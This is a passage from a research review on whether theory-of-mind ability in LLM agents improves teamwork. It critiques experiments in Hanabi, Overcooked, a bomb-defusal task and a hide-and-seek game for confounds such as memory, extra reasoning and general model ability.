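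The correlations don't support advice to train a particular kind of ToM, such as Liang and colleagues' recommendation to prioritise first-order inference. If general ability, successful play or a shared prompt produced the correlation, training that improved only ToM would leave teamwork unchanged.

Stonewall, Ouverson and colleagues (2022), in *An evaluation to determine if reading the mind in the eyes scores ...*, tried two kinds of training to raise people's scores on the Eyes test, hoping that higher scores might lead to better teamwork. Neither significantly improved scores compared with a control group, so the study couldn't show whether higher scores would have helped a team.

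## Experiments that change what agents infer about their partners

Running the same model with and without help in understanding its partner holds its general ability constant, as in the paired social deduction games with and without a belief record. Because the comparison concerns a single model, each game is a data point, and playing more games gives a more precise estimate of the help's effect. But that estimate applies only to the model tested, and the same help may harm another.

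It is harder to change what an agent infers and nothing else. Suppose a Hanabi prompt tells the agent to consider what its partner will conclude from a hint before giving it. The instruction adds text, makes the model reason for longer before it moves, and contains good strategic advice. Any of these could raise the team's score. Researchers need further comparisons to tell them apart:

| Comparison | What it helps to establish |
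|---|---|
| Equally long reasoning about something other than the partner | Whether extra thinking explains the gain |
| The same task advice in both conditions | Whether hints about strategy explain the gain |
| The same prompt with beliefs from a different game | Whether the content of the beliefs matters, or only the added text |
| Correct beliefs supplied by the researchers | Whether the agent can use good information about its partner |
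| Belief questions in both conditions | Whether the change improved inference at all |

Most of the experiments so far include only one or two of these.

### A written record of beliefs

Li and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2023. Three agents search five rooms for five bombs and cut coloured wires in the right order. Each agent has cutters for two of the three colours, sees only the room it is in, and can message its teammates. A perfect score is 90, and the game stops after 30 rounds.

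The GPT-4 agents could see only the previous two rounds. In one condition, they also kept a written record of important facts, such as what each room contained and which colours a bomb needed. The table gives averages over three games per condition.

| Measure | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Team score | 90 | 90 |
| Rounds to finish | 28.3 | 12.3 |
| Valid actions | 71.8% | 86.1% |
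| Correct answers about the agent's own knowledge | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| Correct first-order answers | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| Correct second-order answers | 64.3% | 69.4% |

The difference in speed is about eight standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with three games per condition. Agents with the record were almost as fast as a program trained on the task, which took 11 rounds.

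But the record held each agent's beliefs about the rooms and bombs, not about its teammates. It was mainly a memory aid. Without it, agents sometimes looked for bombs that the team had already defused, or stated a bomb's colours without having inspected it. Better memory could also explain the higher ToM scores, because an agent has to remember where a teammate has been to work out what that teammate knows.

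So a single change raised both the ToM scores and the team's efficiency, and neither improvement necessarily caused the other. Memory may have been a confounder, as general ability can be in comparisons across models. Li and colleagues suggest extending the record to include teammates' beliefs. Comparing the extended record with the original would be a better test of ToM, because both records would help with memory.

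### Supplied deductions in Hanabi

Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 models in Hanabi, in teams of two to five copies of the same model, with ten games for each team size. Their minimal prompt described the visible cards, the discard pile and what each player had learned directly from hints. A richer prompt also listed the colours and numbers still possible for each card. If a hint identified only a player's second card as red, the list for the first card no longer included red. These lists showed an agent what its teammates could know about their own hands, so the prompt gave the agent some information about its partners' beliefs.

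The richer prompt also gave general strategy advice and told the agent to calculate probabilities step by step. Its effect depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Reasoning model? | Change in score (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | +4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | +2.9 |
| o4-mini | Yes | +0.6 |
| GPT-4.1 family | No | −2.4 |
| Grok-3 | No | −3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | No | −4.1 |

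Most reasoning models improved, although o4-mini did not in teams of four and five. Every other model except Mistral Medium 3 got worse. One plausible explanation is that only the reasoning models could use so much information. But the models received the deductions, the advice and the instruction about probabilities together, so we can't tell from these figures which helped or hurt.

In a smaller experiment that separated some of these parts, Ramesh and colleagues had Grok-3 mini play one five-player deal ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 14.5 points with the prompt from the earlier SPIN-Bench benchmark, which includes deductions, and 15.4 when they removed the deductions. It averaged 12.2 with the minimal prompt and 16.1 with the richer prompt, which includes both deductions and the instruction to use them.

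The result suggests that the deductions weren't what made the SPIN-Bench prompt better than the minimal one, but it doesn't show that knowing more about its teammates made Grok-3 mini play worse. With ten runs per prompt, a difference of 0.9 points is statistically significant only if the standard deviation between runs is below about 1 point. Scores on this deal could vary far more than that, since one run with the minimal prompt ended at 3 points. The model could also work out the deductions for itself, because the prompt still listed the hints.

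In another version, the agents had to keep their own notes on what each player could know. Compared with the richer prompt, scores fell by about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3 mini, and 3.7 for both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models evidently had difficulty keeping track of everyone's knowledge through a whole game. But this version also changed other parts of the prompt, so poor inference may not account for the whole drop.

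DeepSeek R1 scored 6 points on SPIN-Bench and 14.2 in this evaluation, a gap larger than any of these effects. Prompt wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Grok-3 mini did better with the SPIN-Bench prompt than with the minimal one. SPIN-Bench didn't report how many games it used or which deals, so readers can't trace the cause. An experiment on ToM should therefore run both conditions with the same set-up and deals, instead of comparing a new result with a published score.

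### Asking agents to think about their partners

A simpler intervention is to ask an agent to write down what its partners are likely to do. Kostka and Chudziak (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* with three agents that deliver food, medicine and security to the districts of a small city. Districts lose health when supplies run low, and the team is scored on the districts' average health at the end.

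The researchers switched two modules on and off. One prompted the agent to state its beliefs about the other agents, and the second prompted it to state its own beliefs about the game, which a logic program checked for contradictions. The researchers tested all four combinations on five models, all now old. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well in every combination. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved with the modules. Llama 3.1 8B did best with only the module about other agents and got worse when the researchers added the second one.

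Kostka and Chudziak conclude that such modules don't automatically improve coordination. They suggest that the extra reasoning overloads weaker models. This is plausible, but they didn't test a version in which the agents reasoned at similar length about something unrelated. They ran no significance tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The agents also announced their plans in a shared memory, so they could often read what a partner was about to do without inferring it.

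Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a ToM module with human partners. Their GPT-4o mini agent made burgers with a partner in a kitchen based on the video game Overcooked. The module inferred the partner's intentions from their past actions and messages.

The researchers first ran ten games with the module and ten without it, using a rule-based program as the partner. The agent averaged 136 points with the module and 115.5 without it. They describe this 20.5-point difference as a significant improvement, but the 95 percent interval calculated from the published standard deviations runs from about −6 to 47, so ten games per version were too few to establish that the module helped.

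It made almost no difference to the scores of 68 human participants. Each person played three games with each agent, without knowing which one had the module, and the researchers compared their best scores. The groups differed in who could send messages:

| Who could send messages | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the human | 175.6 | 168.5 |
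| Nobody | 177.2 | 180.8 |

Averaged over all participants, the difference in team score is −0.2 points, but participants felt that the agent with the module understood them better. The score may have hardly changed because people can adapt to a partner that doesn't adapt to them. A partner's impression of being understood is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the team's result.

Neither study controls for the extra reasoning, but a comparison in *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) partly does. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, played Overcooked with a copy of itself for 30 games in each of three kitchens.

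| Version of the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 94.7 |
| Prompt to consider the partner's goals and next actions | 96.4 |
| Three separate attempts at each decision, then a majority vote | 98.7 |
| Partner's next action and intention included in the prompt | 117.7 |

The prompt about the partner raised the score by 1.7 points, which is less than the standard error of about 2 points if the games are independent. Letting the model reason three times, without mentioning the partner, did at least as well. So the gain from the prompt about the partner may not be real, and if it is, it could easily come from extra thinking.

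In the last row, telling the agent what its partner was about to do raised the score by 23 points, so the agent could use good information about its partner. Prompting the model for this information probably helped so little because it didn't make the model better at inferring it. However, an agent that is told its partner's next action knows more than it could infer even with good ToM, so 23 points is closer to an upper limit than a realistic target.

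### Training better inference

Sivakumaran and colleagues also tried to train the missing skill. Two copies of Qwen3 8B play together, and one writes out its reasoning before it acts. As it writes, it computes internal states, each a long list of numbers. The researchers take ten of these states and train the other copy to produce similar ones from its own view of the game. During play, the trained agent generates ten such states, called ToM tokens, before writing out its reasoning.

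The trained agent averaged 106.7 points in Overcooked, 12 more than the original model. Its accuracy also rose from 55.3 to 64.0 percent on questions about its partner's next action, and from 41.7 to 52.3 percent on second-order questions, which asked what the partner thought the agent was trying to do. Guessing would score 16.7 percent on both.

These results fit the view that better inference improves teamwork, but the training may also have taught agents how to play the game. The partner's reasoning contains information about how to cook and deliver soup as well as about the partner, so an agent that learns to reproduce it could play better without modelling its partner.

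The study partly addresses this with a version trained to write a summary of the partner's reasoning as ordinary text, which averaged only 97.6 points. Exposure to that reasoning was therefore not enough to produce the full gain. But this version represents the information differently from the main one. A more direct control would train ToM tokens on the agent's own reasoning, or on a partner's reasoning from an unrelated moment in the game. Without such a control, we can't tell how much of the 12-point gain comes from ToM.

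Training on Hanabi raises the same difficulty. Ramesh and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on a model judge's ratings of moves. Its Hanabi score rose by 7.5 points with the richer prompt. Its win rate also rose from 61 to 73 percent in a game where ten agents each choose a number and the numbers must add up to a hidden target.

Better tracking of information could explain part of the gain in Hanabi, even though the results look like a general improvement in cooperation. The model's accuracy on questions about events in very long texts also rose, from 37.2 to 43.6 percent, and those questions don't involve a partner. The researchers didn't test ToM separately before and after training, so the result isn't evidence that ToM in particular improved the play.

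### When deeper reasoning makes a team worse

The experiments so far try to give agents better beliefs about their partners. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, instead varied how deeply agents reason about each other. An agent of depth 0 responds to the situation without predicting its partner. An agent of depth $k$ assumes that its partner reasons at depth $k-1$, predicts the partner's action $\hat a$ on that basis, and chooses the action that fits it best:

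$$\hat a=\pi^{(k-1)}(s),\qquad a=\arg\max_{a'}Q(s,\hat a,a')$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $\pi^{(k-1)}$ is the way an agent of depth $k-1$ chooses, and $Q$ is the team's expected reward.

In the simplest game, two agents choose between A and B at the same time, without communicating. They earn 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. Suppose both have just chosen A.

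| Depth | What the agent assumes | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The partner's last choice was A | Switches to B |
| 1 | The partner will switch to B | Stays with A |
| 2 | The partner will stay with A | Switches to B |

Two agents of depth 0 both switch, so they clash again. Two agents of depth 1 each wait for the other to switch. An agent of depth 0 and one of depth 1 immediately choose differently.

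The researchers built all the agents from Llama 3.3 70B and ran each pair 30 times. The table gives results for this game, played over 15 rounds, and for a simple version of Overcooked with a limit of 100 steps. When the two agents in a pair have different depths, the Overcooked figure averages both seating orders.

| Depths of the two agents | Points (maximum 75) | Steps to deliver the soup |
|---|---|---|
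| 0 and 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 96 |
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 84 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 | 97 |
| 0 and 1 | 75 | 44 |
| 1 and 2 | 75 | 50 |

Replacing the depth-0 agent in a 0–1 pair with a second depth-1 agent lowers the score from 75 to 0. Two agents choosing at random would average 37.5. More ToM reasoning can therefore make a team perform worse, even when every agent reasons correctly from its own assumption.

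The result for the two-option game follows almost directly from the definitions, so the experiment mainly confirms that the model can apply them. The agents also don't need ToM to solve this game, since a rule that the first player always stays and the second always switches would earn the same 75 points. Overcooked is a better test because the agents have more possible actions and only sometimes get in each other's way.

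Mu and colleagues then built an adaptive agent that tries to detect its partner's depth. It predicts what partners of depths 0, 1 and 2 would do and relies on the depth that has produced the fewest wrong predictions. With partners of fixed depth, it scored at least 70 of 75 points. But two copies of this agent scored 0 when paired together, because they made the same mistakes and switched depths at the same time. A version that chose a depth at random, favoring those that had predicted well, averaged between 64 and 68 points when paired with a copy of itself.

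The benefit is smaller in less artificial conditions. With a mixture of partners in Overcooked, the first adaptive agent averaged 48 steps, compared with 49 for a program that had learned the game by trial and error. In the test by Sivakumaran and colleagues, an adaptive agent based on Qwen3 8B averaged 98.9 points, 4 more than the ordinary agent.

Matching also matters less when agents have more ways to succeed. With three options instead of two, and a setting that made the model's choices more random, mismatched pairs scored between 41 and 66 points and matched pairs between 47 and 74 in the version where agents remembered only the last round. Random play would average 50. The researchers changed both features at once, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

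This problem is most serious when similar agents act simultaneously and have to take different roles. Hanabi players take turns and see each other's moves, so mismatched depth probably matters less in the games that produced the 0.76 correlation. Still, a high second-order score doesn't guarantee that a model will work well with its partner.

### Better play without better inference

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, came closest to separating what agents infer from how they use it. Their game is a competitive form of hide-and-seek, so it tests how agents model an opponent, not how they cooperate. Each player chooses one of two places. When the choices match, the seeker gains a point and the hider loses one, and when they differ, the reverse happens.

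The opponents are programs that learn during the game. The researchers can see an opponent's current prediction of the model's next choice and how likely the opponent is to make each of its own choices.

Qwen2.5 7B played better after training on examples of games that included the best reply to the opponent's actual move. Against a program that reasons at second order, its average payoff over 50 rounds rose from −13.5 to +2.3 as the seeker and from −14.4 to −1.2 as the hider.

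As the seeker, the model went from winning 36.5 percent of rounds to 52.3 percent. A seeker that chose by tossing a coin would win half the rounds against any opponent. Most of the improvement could therefore come from becoming less predictable, which requires no understanding of the opponent.

A related version, trained to name the opponent's strategy and next move before acting, also played better. When asked to estimate what the opponent believed, it had a mean squared error of 0.0161, worse than the 0.0105 it would have scored by always answering 50 percent. Its estimates of the opponent's next action were also worse than a constant guess, though better than before training.

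The comparison with a constant guess is slightly harsh, because such a guess does well when the opponents' beliefs are typically only about 10 percentage points away from 50 percent. A model in this game also needs to know only which option is more likely, and it can get that right even if its percentage is inaccurate. The test used only six short matches. Still, the result gives no sign that the better play came from accurate beliefs about the opponent.

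#### Predicting first and acting second

Xie and colleagues also tested prompts that make a model, before it acts, name its opponent's strategy, predict the opponent's next move and state the best reply. With these prompts, GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken, gained 9.0 points per match as the hider against the second-order program (95 percent interval 3.9 to 14.1). Its 1.7-point gain as the seeker could be due to chance.

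Qwen2.5 32B lost 26.8 points as the seeker against a simpler program that repeats winning moves and switches after losing. The two Qwen runs differed in some settings besides the prompt, so the prompt may not explain the whole loss.

Predicting first can't help a model that draws the wrong conclusion from its prediction. In a separate analysis, an untrained Qwen2.5 7B stated a best reply that followed from its own prediction in 959 of 1,000 decisions as the hider, but in only 394 as the seeker. It mostly picked the place where it didn't expect its opponent, which is right for a hider and wrong for a seeker. As in the always-rock experiment, better predictions would not have improved its play as the seeker.

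#### Supplying the correct belief

Xie and colleagues tested whether a model could use correct information. They took 54 decisions from six recorded matches and gave GPT-5.4 one of three beliefs, always in the same format: its own earlier estimate of what the opponent believed, the opponent's actual belief, or a belief from a different match.

GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 36 of the 54 decisions (66.7 percent) with its own estimates and in 52 (96.3 percent) with the correct beliefs. With the correct beliefs, the expected payoff it missed per decision was 0.19 points lower (interval 0.11 to 0.27).

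The beliefs from other matches are a control because they add the same kind of text without the right content. GPT-5.4 missed 0.30 more points per decision with them than with the correct beliefs (interval 0.20 to 0.39), so the benefit came from the content of the beliefs, not from the extra line in the prompt. The model also did worse with beliefs from other matches than with its own estimates, so a ToM module that supplies confident but wrong beliefs could do harm.

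Using a correct belief in this game takes little reasoning, because the model should do the opposite of what the opponent expects. Suppose the opponent expects the model to choose the first place. A hiding opponent will tend to hide in the second, so the model should look there. A seeking opponent will tend to look in the first, so the model should hide in the second.

In a separate test with 24 matches, asking GPT-5.4 to first estimate what the opponent expected didn't reliably improve its prediction of the opponent's action. These belief estimates were again worse than a constant guess. But when the researchers supplied the opponent's exact rules, the model calculated the opponent's probabilities almost perfectly at 52 of 54 points. The model's main weakness was therefore inferring how an unknown opponent worked from the moves alone.

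These 54 decisions came from recorded games, so the model's choices couldn't affect what happened next. In a live game, the opponent would notice the change in the model's play and adapt. A cooperative partner would have the opposite incentive and might try to be predictable, which could make its beliefs easier to infer.

#### A cooperative version

The same comparison would be possible in Hanabi. Before a player acts on a hint, researchers could give the player the real reason for the hint, the player's own interpretation, or a reason from another game. The real reasons would come from a rule-based partner such as FireFlower, and the games could continue normally to the end.

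Running this experiment with many models would also help explain the correlation between ToM and team success. If poor inference holds back the models with low ToM scores, they should gain the most from learning their partners' real reasons, and their teams should close some of the gap with the stronger ones. If they mainly lack general ability, much of the gap should remain, because they would still make mistakes with the cards even when they knew what their partners meant.
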